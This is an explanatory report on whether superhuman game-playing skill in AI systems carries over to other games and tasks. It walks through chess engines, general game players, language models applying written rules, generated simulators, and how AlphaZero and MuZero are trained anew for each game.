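# Does superhuman game-playing skill generalize across domains?

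## What it means for game-playing skill to generalize

Computer programs play many games better than any person. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, and Libratus later beat top professionals at a two-player form of poker. Such skill generalizes if it also helps with a variant of the same game, a different game, or a task that is not a game.

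In *Learning to Play*, a textbook whose preface dates from 2020, Plaat (2026) says that a machine that excels at a game usually won't do well at other things, because machine intelligence has almost always been highly specialized. People tend to assume otherwise, which he attributes to our habit of treating machines as human. A person has to be very clever to win at Go, and a very clever person would probably do well at other things, so we expect the same of the machine. Plaat's view was a fair summary of the systems he describes, but it may not hold for every system built since. To check any particular one, we need a few concepts.

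### How a program plays a game

A game consists of situations, the actions the rules allow in each one, and a result. In chess, the situation is the board position and whose turn it is, the actions are the legal moves, and the result is a win, a draw or a loss, which programmers usually write as +1, 0 and −1.

A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. It may give a single action or a probability for each action, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s. A *value function*, written V(s), estimates the final result to expect from situation s. A chess position with a value of +0.9 is nearly won.

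*Search* means examining possible future moves before choosing one. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the program works backwards from the end of each line of play it has examined, taking the highest value among the continuations on its own turns and the lowest on its opponent's. In tic-tac-toe, a program can follow every line to the end of the game. Plaat gives estimates of about 10^47 positions for chess and 10^170 for Go, so in those games the search has to stop partway, and the value function assigns a number to each position where it stopped.

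Programmers can write a value function by hand, for instance by counting pieces. The alternative is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system acts, receives rewards, and adjusts itself so as to collect more reward in future. One standard procedure, temporal-difference learning, changes the value of a situation after each move:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next situation, R is the reward that came with it, α is a small number that sets the size of the adjustment, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a position valued at 0.2 leads to one valued at 0.6, with no reward yet. With γ at 1 and α at 0.1, the first position's new value is 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 0.24. Over many games, wins and losses at the end come to affect the values of much earlier positions.

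No table could hold a number for every position in Go, so a neural network approximates the function instead. Training adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned. The formula above isn't specific to any game, but weights trained on chess are specific to chess. Much of the confusion about generality comes from assuming that the weights are as general as the formula.

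Learning of this kind takes a lot of practice. In *self-play*, a system learns by playing against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. That much practice usually also requires a *simulator*, a program that computes the result of each action, so that the system can practise without performing the real activity. The rules of a board game are enough to write a perfect simulator, but most activities outside games have no comparable simulator.

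Games also differ in what the players can see. Chess and Go are games of *perfect information*, meaning that everything relevant is visible on the board. Poker is a game of *hidden information*, and so is the strategy game StarCraft, where a player sees only part of the map. A poker player's bets reveal something about their cards, so a strong player has to vary their actions enough that opponents can't infer the hand from the bet. A method that works for games of perfect information may therefore need substantial changes before it works for poker.

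### What "superhuman" does and does not claim

In this report, *superhuman* means stronger than the best human players at a stated game under stated conditions. Researchers have often used the word more loosely, most clearly in work on Atari video games.

The usual Atari scale sets random play at 0% and a human baseline at 100%. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the human world records on that scale and found a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading learning algorithm of the time, had a median of roughly 200%. That is above the human baseline, but Rainbow beat the world record on only three of 58 games when play had no time limit, and on none when play stopped after five minutes. Later agents scored higher. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) rejected a claim of superhuman performance for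 one that had passed the usual baseline on all 57 games of a standard set, again because the world records are much higher.

Test conditions matter as much as the choice of humans. Many Atari evaluations stopped play after 30 minutes, whereas the record holders had played for hours. The same actions also always led to the same states in the emulator, so an algorithm could memorize one good sequence of button presses and replay it without responding to the screen. Toromanoff and colleagues followed earlier recommendations and had the emulator repeat actions at random. They also withheld two hints that previous experimenters had supplied, a signal at each lost life and a list of the buttons that had any effect in the game. With play still capped at 30 minutes, Rainbow's median score fell from 4.20% of the world record in the original results to 2.61%.

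Even a superhuman result that meets the strict definition doesn't show how much practice the system needed or how well it would cope if the rules changed slightly. It also gives no evidence about how well the system would play a second game.

### The method, the weights and background knowledge

When a developer reports success in a new game, it is worth asking what exactly came across from the old one.

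The learning method may be the only thing that generalizes. *Method reuse* means applying the same learning procedure to a new game while learning new weights. The algorithm DQN was an early success: it reached reasonable scores on many Atari games with one network design and one group of settings. But each game needed its own training run. Toromanoff and colleagues estimated that this took about a week per game on one graphics processor, or more than a year for all 61 games in their set. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent example, DreamerV3, in their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*. It uses one training configuration on more than 150 tasks and learns a separate policy for each. This is a real kind of generality, since nobody has to redesign the algorithm for every task, but it belongs to the procedure and not to the trained agent. Mastering Pong this way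 doesn't help with Breakout, because training starts over with new weights.

*Weight transfer* means carrying weights trained on one game into another, with or without further training. It could plausibly work because games share features. Luo and colleagues distinguish three: what objects look like, what the controls do, and how the rules work. A network might keep its ability to steer with a mouse without having learned what wins the new game, in which case a respectable score would be evidence only of its steering. Earlier training can also make performance on the new task worse, which researchers call *negative transfer*. For example, if red objects are prizes in one game and traps in the next, a network that learned to collect them will lose points.

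Knowledge can also come from sources other than play. A *foundation model* is a large model pretrained on broad text, image or other data and then adapted to many uses. Its knowledge is also stored in its weights, but it comes from the pretraining data, which may have included a game's rules, strategy guides, or even source code. Such a model can play sensibly from the first move of a game it has never played.

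This helps the model's users but makes testing harder, because a model may have read a lot about a game it has never played. Luo and colleagues describe how SpireBench, a test built on the card game *Slay the Spire*, addressed this by consistently renaming every term in the game. The rules stayed the same, but the words no longer matched anything the models might have read. Comparing the two versions showed that the models' performance had depended partly on prior knowledge of the game. A foundation model also needs a *harness*, the software that feeds it observations, manages its memory and carries out its actions, and the harness can account for part of a good score.

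### How much practice the new game allows

The other thing to ask is how much the system trained on the new game before anyone measured it.

With *retraining*, the system learns the new game from fresh weights, so only the method carries over. With *fine-tuning*, it starts from weights trained elsewhere and continues training on the new game. With *zero-shot* play, it plays the new game without any training on it. A *held-out game* is one that developers keep out of training so they can use it as a test.

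A test on a held-out game is zero-shot only if the network gets no training on that game first. "Multi-Game Decision Transformers", for example, trained one network on 41 Atari games and then evaluated fine-tuning on five others. That experiment measures how good a starting point the old weights are for learning new games, not how well the network plays them before any training. To interpret a fine-tuning result, we need to compare it with the score of a fresh network that gets the same amount of practice on the new game, because the practice alone might explain the score.

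Some systems fall between zero-shot use and fine-tuning. REGENT keeps its weights fixed in a new game, but it needs demonstrations of that game, from which it retrieves examples to help it choose actions. Luo and colleagues count this as a separate kind of transfer, which seems right.

With these distinctions in hand, consider the sentence "the system plays three games". It can describe at least three quite different achievements.

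| What the developers built | Training on the third game | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Three networks from one method | Full training, from fresh weights | The method works on more than one game |
| One network trained on all three games | Full training, alongside the other two | One set of weights can hold several skills |
| One network trained on two of the games | None | Something learned in two games helps in a third |

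AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, belongs in the top row because Plaat describes it as three almost identical systems, each with its own specialism. Gato, a single policy that covers Atari games, robotics and language, belongs in the middle row. If a network has practised all the tasks it performs, its results show its capacity but little about how it handles unfamiliar tasks, so Gato's range alone does not put it in the bottom row. Only the bottom row is direct evidence of how a system plays a game it has not trained on.

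### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet gave the most influential account of why these differences matter. He distinguishes skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he defines intelligence as that efficiency. It depends on four things: the range of tasks, how hard it is to generalize to them, the system's priors (what is built in before it starts), and its experience (what it has practised on). If two systems reach the same level at the same game, the one that had less built in and practised less is more intelligent by this measure.

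Skill at a game is weak evidence of generalization because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge (priors) or training data. ARC Prize, an organization that runs puzzle and game benchmarks based on Chollet's ideas, says that unlimited amounts of either can mask a system's own ability to generalize. A programmer who knows chess can write that knowledge into an evaluation function, and a company with enough computers can generate more games of self-play than any human could play in a lifetime. Both methods produce a strong player, but that strength doesn't show how the system would perform in a game its developers had not prepared for.

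Chollet distinguishes the network, which has skill at a particular game, from the training algorithm that produced it, which can acquire other skills. He also grades generalization by how much new tasks differ from earlier ones. Local generalization means handling new cases of a known task, broad generalization means handling a wide family of related tasks, and extreme generalization means handling tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. He proposes testing an AI built to play Dota 2, a team-based video game, on new games.

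Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency, though it treats efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that a benchmark made of one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

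Both objections concern the word "intelligence", which we mostly don't need when judging whether game-playing skill generalizes. Alongside any score, we should still report what the developers built into the system and how much it practised. A system that learns very inefficiently can still become superhuman where it can practise extensively, so efficiency matters mainly when practice is scarce or the system must succeed on its first attempt.

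### The order of the checks

The checks start inside a single game and move outwards:

1. programs built for one game, and programs that can play any game from its written rules;
2. what a system has to relearn for each game when only the method stays the same;
3. small changes to the game on which the system trained;
4. a trained network moved to a different game;
5. agents in 3D video games that they did not train on;
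6. foundation models in games with unfamiliar rules;
7. tasks outside games, after training on games;
8. conflict in the real world.

This order is by topic and only roughly by difficulty. Luo and colleagues point out that a new mode of a familiar game can change the rules substantially, while two games with different titles may share controls and objectives.

The last item is why the question matters beyond computer science. Some people who argue that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything) could defeat humanity assume that it would beat us the way a chess engine beats a human player. If it turns out that a system needs fresh practice to win at each new task, they also have to explain how it would get practice at defeating humanity.

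## Engines for one game and programs that play from written rules

The strongest chess programs play only chess. General game players can play almost any board game once they receive its rules, but they are far weaker than specialized programs at hard games. Most of the difference comes from how much work people do in advance to prepare a program for a particular game.

### Inside a chess engine

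A classical chess engine combines search with a value function, which chess programmers call an evaluation function. Plaat traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue used it in 1997, on chips IBM had built for chess. Stockfish, a free program that has been among the strongest engines for more than a decade, also uses it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, describes the parts of the 2016 Stockfish in detail and says that Deep Blue had most of the same ones.

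The search is called *alpha-beta*. It gives the same answer as examining every line to a fixed depth, but skips lines that can't affect the choice. Suppose the engine has calculated that move A guarantees it at least +0.3. It then examines move B and finds a reply that lowers the value to −0.5. The opponent can choose that reply, so B is worth at most −0.5, and the engine rejects B without examining the other replies. If every position offers b moves and the engine looks d moves ahead, a full search covers about b^d positions. Alpha-beta needs only about 2b^(d/2) if it always tries the best move first. With 35 moves per position and a depth of eight, that is about 3 million positions instead of 2 trillion.

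This algorithm isn't specific to chess, but how much search it saves depends on trying good moves early, and Stockfish uses a lot of chess knowledge to do that. It orders captures by the value of the pieces involved and searches further after a check. It also uses *null-move pruning*, which tests whether a position stays good even if the engine gives up a turn. This works because having to move is rarely a disadvantage in chess. In a game where it often is, null-move pruning would discard good lines.

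The 2016 Stockfish scored a position s with a weighted sum:

v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

Each φ measures one feature, such as extra pawns, king safety or possession of both bishops, and each w is the weight of that feature. If a pawn counts for 1 and the pair of bishops for 0.5, a player who has both bishops but is a pawn down scores −0.5. People chose the features and set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The sum is unreliable during an exchange of pieces, so Stockfish plays out the pending captures before computing it.

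In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to do this scoring, and they have since removed the handwritten features. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Shogi programmers invented this kind of network, and Stockfish's developers reused the design but trained new weights on chess positions.

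Engines can also look up moves in an opening book, which lists good moves for the start of the game, and in endgame tables, which give the best move in every position with up to six pieces and in some with seven. Programmers calculate these tables by working backwards from finished games.

| Part | What another game could reuse | What belongs to chess |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta search | The whole algorithm, for two-player games of perfect information | Nothing |
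| Move ordering and pruning | Trying first the moves that worked in similar positions | Piece values, extra depth after checks, the null-move assumption |
| Handwritten evaluation | The weighted sum | Every feature and weight |
| Neural evaluation | The network design and the training method | The inputs and the weights |
| Opening book | The idea of storing moves | Every stored move |
| Endgame tables | Working backwards from the end | Every entry |

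According to Silver and colleagues, adapting such a program to another problem takes significant human effort. People have made that effort for shogi, whose best programs at the time also used alpha-beta search with many adaptations of their own. The design generalizes reasonably well, but only because programmers adapt it.

### Games as logic

In general game playing, programmers can't tailor their program to a particular game because they don't know which games it will face. The program receives the rules in a formal language shortly before play and has to choose each move within a time limit.

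Programs that play from written rules are older than the research field. Zillions of Games, a commercial program from 1998, could already play many board games and puzzles from their rules. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (Sacré, 2025) traces the academic work to a Stanford University competition in 2005. ClunePlayer won that year by deriving an evaluation function automatically from the rules. CadiaPlayer won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 by simulating large numbers of games, and WoodStock, which treated the choice of a move as a problem of satisfying constraints, won the last Stanford competition in 2016. Since 2022 there have been competitions based on Ludii, a newer system with a more convenient language for rules. Most of these programs had no trained weights, so they reused only a method from one game to the next.

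The Stanford competitions used the *Game Description Language* (GDL), which represents a game as logical facts and rules. Consider a very small game, in which two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The core of its description could look like this:

```
(role first)  (role second)
(init (pile 4))
(init (turn first))

(<= (legal ?p (take ?k))
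    (true (turn ?p))
    (true (pile ?n))
    (minus ?n ?k ?m))

(<= (next (pile ?m))
    (does ?p (take ?k))
    (true (pile ?n))
    (minus ?n ?k ?m))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, and the arrow means "if". The first rule makes it legal for player p to take k counters if it is p's turn, the pile holds n counters, and the description lists a result for n minus k. GDL has no built-in arithmetic, so the description has to include subtraction facts such as (minus 4 1 3). The second rule gives the size of the pile after a move. A complete description also has rules that pass the turn, give the waiting player an empty move, end the game and assign the scores.

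In Game Description Language (GDL), anything a program can't derive from the rules counts as false. This applies to the next state too, so if a chess description omits the rule that keeps unmoved pieces on the board, they all vanish after the first move. Sacré describes writing GDL as tedious, since even a change of board size can require extensive rewriting. Logical inference is also slow, which is a problem for a program that has to simulate thousands of games before each move.

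### Monte Carlo tree search

A program that has only just received the rules has no evaluation function, and *Monte Carlo tree search* is a way to do without one. It estimates how good a move is by playing the game out many times, partly at random, and counting the wins. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree of positions it has stored so far and picks the move with the highest score at each one.
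2. When it reaches a position where some move is still untried, it makes that move and adds the new position to the tree.
3. From there it plays random moves until the game ends.
4. It updates the average result and the visit count of every stored move along the way.

The usual score for move a in situation s is

score(a) = Q(s,a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average result of the move so far, N(s) is the number of times the program has visited the situation, and N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried the move there. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has tried only a few times. The constant c sets the balance between them and is often √2. On the opponent's turns, the program uses the same formula with the opponent's results.

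Suppose the program moves first in the counter game, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The first five simulations might go as follows.

| Simulation | Score of "take 1" | Score of "take 2" | How the game went | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | take 1, then 1, 1, 1 | loss |
| 2 | tried once | untried | take 2, then 1, 1 | win |
| 3 | 1.18 | 2.18 | take 2, then 2 | loss |
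| 4 | 1.48 | 1.55 | take 2, then 1, 1 | win |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.63 | take 1, then 2, 1 | win |

At this point "take 2" has the better average, with two wins out of three, but it is the losing move because it leaves two counters and the opponent can take both. The tree now contains both of the opponent's replies, and the formula will pick the winning one more and more often, so the average for "take 2" will fall towards 0. "Take 1" leaves three counters, and whatever the opponent takes, the program can take the rest. Its average will rise towards 1 as the program finds the right replies. Given enough simulations, the program will choose correctly without having been told anything about strategy.

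### Why general players stay weak in deep games

In the counter game, a random opponent finds the refutation of "take 2" half the time. In chess there may be one good reply out of 35. If punishing a mistake takes three exact moves, a random player would find them about once in 43,000 attempts, so a losing move can look fine for a long time. The tree search eventually corrects such errors, but only in the lines it has time to visit often.

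Silver and colleagues note that chess programs using traditional Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than those using alpha-beta search. In Go, Monte Carlo tree search greatly improved on alpha-beta, because nobody knew how to write a good evaluation function for the game. Even so, Plaat says that Go programs stayed around strong amateur level for years before AlphaGo.

General players also have less time per position than specialists, because they interpret logic instead of running code written for one game. They lack most of the game-specific knowledge in the right-hand column of the table of engine parts. AlphaZero's developers judged them weak compared with engines built for a single game, which seems fair. AlphaZero keeps the tree search but guides it with a trained network instead of random play. Goldwaser and Thielscher (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Game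 Playing*, extended this algorithm to games described in GDL and reported competitive results. The extended algorithm has to train on each game first, so it doesn't suit a player who must start at once.

### Language models as readers of rules

Large language models are another way to handle unfamiliar rules because they can read them in English or GDL, but they may not apply them accurately. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave four models the GDL descriptions of 35 games and compared their answers with an exact interpreter's. The table shows the share of completely correct answers, averaged over the games.

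| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State after one given move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| Complete list of legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| State after five given moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Five legal moves of the model's own choice, with the final state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

Errors accumulate because each state depends on the one before. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had an independent 4.4% chance of error at every move, it would get about 80% of the five-move states right, but it got 73%. The same calculation gives 41% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got 59%. So the errors don't occur at a single fixed rate, probably because some games are easy for a model at any length, while in others it makes an error almost immediately.

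Part of the decline also comes from invalid syntax rather than faulty reasoning. In a game called Battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 95% after one move to 30% after five, while the weaker Flash got every five-move state right. Świechowski and colleagues report that Pro often identified the correct facts there but wrote them in invalid syntax, which scored zero. Models also made more substantive mistakes, such as proposing diagonal moves that no rule allowed and, in one game, applying sensible rules that the game's author had forgotten to write down. In chess, Pro produced the complete list of legal moves only 15% of the time.

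The researchers also replaced the meaningful names in the rules to see how much the models relied on words like "capture". Pro's accuracy over five moves fell from 73% to 64% with random strings as names, and to 52% with ordinary but irrelevant words such as "chair". The researchers call the overall loss mild, which is reasonable for Pro but not for GPT-OSS 120B, which dropped from 39% to below 9% in every renamed version. These results are for 2025 models, and stronger ones have appeared since. The researchers checked the models' answers against an ordinary interpreter, which makes none of these mistakes.

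Playing well is harder than predicting states. In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested models on 118 simple arcade-style games from General Video Game AI, a framework that extends general game playing to video games. At each step, the model received the rules in English and a map made of text characters, and replied with one action. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, never won 477 of the 540 levels.

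On a subset of six games, o3-mini was the most consistent of the language models. It won 80% of its attempts at Aliens and 72% at Zelda, while OLETS, a search program with no game-specific knowledge, won 100% and 76%. o3-mini did better than OLETS in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, winning 52% to 24%, but it never won Boulder Dash, where OLETS won 56%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models because they had no memory of earlier steps and no simulator, whereas search programs in this framework can try out actions before choosing. However, when Li and colleagues added a history of earlier steps, they found no significant improvement.

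### Letting the model write the simulator

If language models are good at reading rules but unreliable at applying them, they could translate the rules into code once and leave the play to ordinary software. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that does this. The system gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in English and the records of five games played with random moves. The model then writes a Python program that lists the legal moves, computes the next state, detects the end of the game and assigns the rewards. The system checks this program against every recorded move and sends any error messages back to the model, until the program passes all the checks or the model has used up its 500 attempts. Monte Carlo tree search then uses 1,000 simulations to choose each move.

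For games with hidden information, the model also writes a function that guesses the hidden cards from what the player has seen. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that search can start immediately, without training, as long as the generated code is correct.

Lehrach and colleagues tested ten games, including four they invented so that the games couldn't be in the model's training data. In the five games of perfect information, the generated programs predicted at least 99.9% of new moves correctly, and the model usually needed fewer than 20 attempts. The method failed on gin rummy, which has complicated scoring. After 500 attempts, the program still got more than a fifth of new moves wrong.

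The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing directly, in nine of the ten games, but in some games it won mostly because Gemini forfeited. In backgammon the system won all 200 games by forfeit, for instance because Gemini attempted an illegal move. In an invented version of chess it also won all 200, 189 of them by forfeit. These results show that generated code is a much better way to stay within the rules, but they are almost no evidence about strategic skill. Connect four is better evidence, because only three of the system's 200 wins in 200 games were forfeits.

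The system also played a harder opponent, the same tree search running on the true rules. If the generated program is correct, the two should be about equally strong, and Lehrach and colleagues say that they were. In connect four, the system's 49% win rate is consistent with this. In backgammon, however, it won only 8% of games when it moved first and 7% when it moved second. Its simulator was wrong on fewer than one in a thousand tested moves, and these errors may or may not explain the low win rate.

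Such rare errors can matter. In the single-author preprint *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied a small board game with a tiebreak rule that decides 2.5% of games played at random but about half of those played competently. A simulator without this rule can score perfectly when checked on random games. A search that used such a simulator scored 40.4% over 4,800 games against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the true rules.

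If a rule comes up in a fraction r of random games, the probability that it appears in none of N random games is (1 − r)^N. When r is 2.5%, that probability is 88% for five games and 8% for a hundred. Aguilar Martín multiplies this probability by the loss in playing strength to get the expected damage. In his experiments, the language models correctly coded the rules they were given but never worked out the missing one from examples, however many he supplied. Code World Models therefore depend on complete written rules, and a fair check of the simulator should include positions from skilled play.

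### Telling competent play from superhuman play

When developers say that their system can play any game, the most informative detail is usually the opponent it was tested against. Beating a random player shows some ability to pursue the game's goal, and beating a language model that keeps forfeiting shows that the system can make legal moves. Neither of these results, nor a draw with generic search, compares the system with a strong human. To call it superhuman at a game, we need results from matches against the best human players, or against a program that already beats them, with the thinking time stated. We need these results for each game separately, because a system can have a high average across a hundred games and still play at an amateur level in every deep one.

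Some games allow a stricter test because mathematicians have solved them. In connect four, the first player can always win with perfect play. The Code World Model system never lost to Gemini, but it lost 31 of the 100 games in which it moved first against generic search, so its play is some way from perfect.

Where no solution exists, an easy alternative is to test the system against a generic search program that has the true rules and far more time, for instance 100,000 simulations per move instead of 1,000. If this opponent wins easily, the game allows much stronger play than the system's. Beating this opponent isn't enough to show that the system is superhuman, since in chess even a lot of random simulation is a poor substitute for a good evaluation function.

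Organizers should pick the games after developers have submitted their systems, as the general game playing competitions did. Otherwise developers can prepare for those games much as chess programmers prepare for chess. Newly invented games are the best protection against this, but they have no expert players. A system might beat everyone who tries such a game on its first day, and we still wouldn't know how it compares with people who had practised for years.

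## What AlphaZero, MuZero and Student of Games relearn for each game

General game players can start playing any game immediately, but they remain weak at hard ones. AlphaZero, MuZero and Student of Games play hard games far better, but only after long training on each one. For all three, the developers reused the learning method across games but trained new weights for each game.

This is easy to miss because developers use one name for the method and for every player it produces. We can separate the two by listing, for each game, what stayed fixed, what people supplied and what the system learned from scratch. We should also check whether people adjusted the settings for each game, since a method that needs a lot of adjustment is less general than it looks.

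### How AlphaZero learns

The final results for AlphaZero are in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, which appeared in 2018 and revised some of the preprint's figures. AlphaZero has one neural network with two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, p gives a probability for every move, and v estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. So the network supplies both a policy and a value function. Both outputs are useless at first because the network's weights start out random.

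AlphaZero improves them with the help of Monte Carlo tree search, which it changes in two ways. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaZero takes the network's v as the result instead of playing random moves to the end of the game. It also uses p to decide which moves deserve attention. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper on MuZero, give the formula for choosing a move within the search. Slightly simplified, it is

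score(a) = Q(s,a) + C × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

As before, Q is the move's average result so far and N is the number of visits. P is the network's probability for the move, and C is about 1.25 in searches of this size.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. Results are measured from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network gave move A a probability of 0.60, and after 80 tries A has an average of 0.50. It gave move B only 0.05, but after 4 tries B has an average of 0.70. A scores about 0.59 and B about 0.83, so the search tries B next despite its lower probability. A third move, untried and with a probability of 0.001, scores about 0.01, and the search will probably never try it. This selectivity is how AlphaZero managed with 60,000 positions per second in chess, while Stockfish examined 60 million.

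In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move and plays both sides. It converts the visit counts into a new set of move probabilities, π, and picks its move from those. It also adds some random noise at the current position, so that it sometimes tries moves the network dislikes. When the game ends, AlphaZero records the result z as +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, called the *loss*:

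loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the predicted result is wrong. The second is large when the network's move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third keeps the weights θ from growing too big.

For example, suppose the network gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values the position at v = 0.1. The search then makes 20%, 70% and 10% of its visits to those moves, and the player to move goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, and the second is about 1.14. Training raises v and shifts the probabilities towards 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, where the second term would reach its minimum of about 0.80.

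The search looks ahead, so it usually picks better moves than the network would alone. It therefore gives the network better training targets than the network's own first guesses. The improved network then makes the next search better, and no part of this cycle is specific to chess.

Chess was also a fair test because DeepMind had developed the method for Go. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used a *convolutional* network, which applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere on the board. That suits Go, where the rules are the same at every point and stones interact with their neighbours. It is less suited to chess, where a pawn's options depend on its row and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaGo Zero also got eight times as much training data by rotating and reflecting board positions, which isn't valid in chess. AlphaZero kept the network design but dropped the rotations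 and reflections.

### Three players from one method

*AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), described "a single system that taught itself from scratch" to play three games. In the more precise scientific paper, Silver and colleagues reported training a separate instance for each game, each starting with random weights.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
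| Layers of board data fed to the network | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Moves that the policy covers | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Time to overtake a reference program | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 2 hours (Elmo) | 30 hours (the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol) |
| Final match | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish | Won 91.2% against Elmo | Won 61% against AlphaGo Zero |

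The training times are short because DeepMind used so many machines. During each run, 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips, called TPUs, played the games, while 16 newer ones trained the network. According to the preprint by Silver and colleagues, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in the chess run and 24 million in the shogi run. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. AlphaZero played roughly 240 times as many in its nine hours of chess training.

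The opponents were programs that already played better than the best humans, so AlphaZero was superhuman at all three games in the strict sense. The hardware in the chess match was unequal, with Stockfish running on 44 ordinary processor cores and AlphaZero on four TPUs. But AlphaZero also beat Stockfish when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and it won further matches against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book. Unfair hardware or openings are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

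People gave AlphaZero little knowledge compared with what they write into a chess engine by hand, and Silver and colleagues list it in the preprint. AlphaZero had the complete rules, which its search used to compute the position after each move, recognize the end of the game and score it. People also designed the format of the inputs and outputs. The chess input has 14 layers for each of the last eight positions, most of them marking where one type of piece stands, plus seven layers for details such as castling rights. The output represents each move as a starting square and one of 73 ways to leave it. People also chose the amount of exploration noise based on the typical number of legal moves in each game, and set a maximum game length.

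Almost everything else stayed the same across the games. The final paper lists only two exceptions, the exploration noise and the learning-rate schedule. The format used to represent moves probably mattered little, because in chess and shogi a plain list of possible moves worked almost as well as the structured version, although training was slightly slower.

The rules are the most valuable item on the list because they gave AlphaZero a perfect simulator for its tens of millions of games.

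"The same network" also can't mean the same trained network, because the input and output formats differ between games. The Go player takes 17 layers of input data and chooses among 362 moves, while the chess player takes 119 layers and chooses among 4,672. Using the Go network in the chess program would require replacing at least its first and last parts.

### MuZero learns a model of the game

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, removes the rules from the search. It learns to predict the consequences of moves, using three functions that it trains together:

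- representation: s₀ = h(what MuZero has observed so far)
- dynamics: (rₖ, sₖ) = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)
- prediction: (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ)

Suppose MuZero is evaluating a knight move in chess. The representation function h converts the recent board positions into a large set of numbers called a hidden state, s₀. The dynamics function g takes s₀ and the knight move and produces a new hidden state, s₁, and a predicted reward, r₁. The prediction function f converts s₁ into move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. To evaluate the opponent's reply, MuZero applies g again to s₁ and the reply, without computing the board position after either move.

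To train these functions, MuZero takes a position from a game it has played and the five moves that followed. It runs g along the same five moves and compares its predictions at each step with what it recorded:

loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + c‖θ‖²

The sum covers the starting position and the five steps after it. No term requires the hidden state to match the real board, so the state can leave out anything that doesn't help predict rewards, values and good moves. Earlier systems that learned a model often tried to predict every pixel of the next screen, and so used much of their capacity on irrelevant detail.

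Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that AlphaZero's search needs the rules to compute the next position, exclude illegal moves, and stop when a game is over. MuZero's search uses a learned model instead. It can therefore consider illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give them low probabilities because they never occur in the games it trains on. The search can also continue past checkmate, and the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

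This reduces what people have to supply, but MuZero still practises in an *environment*, a program that carries out each chosen move and returns the new position and the result. For chess, this program contains the rules, so the paper's claim that MuZero works "without any knowledge of the game rules" is easy to misread. The environment also provides the legal moves in the actual position, though not in imagined ones. Without an environment, MuZero would have no games to learn from, and its dynamics function would remain random.

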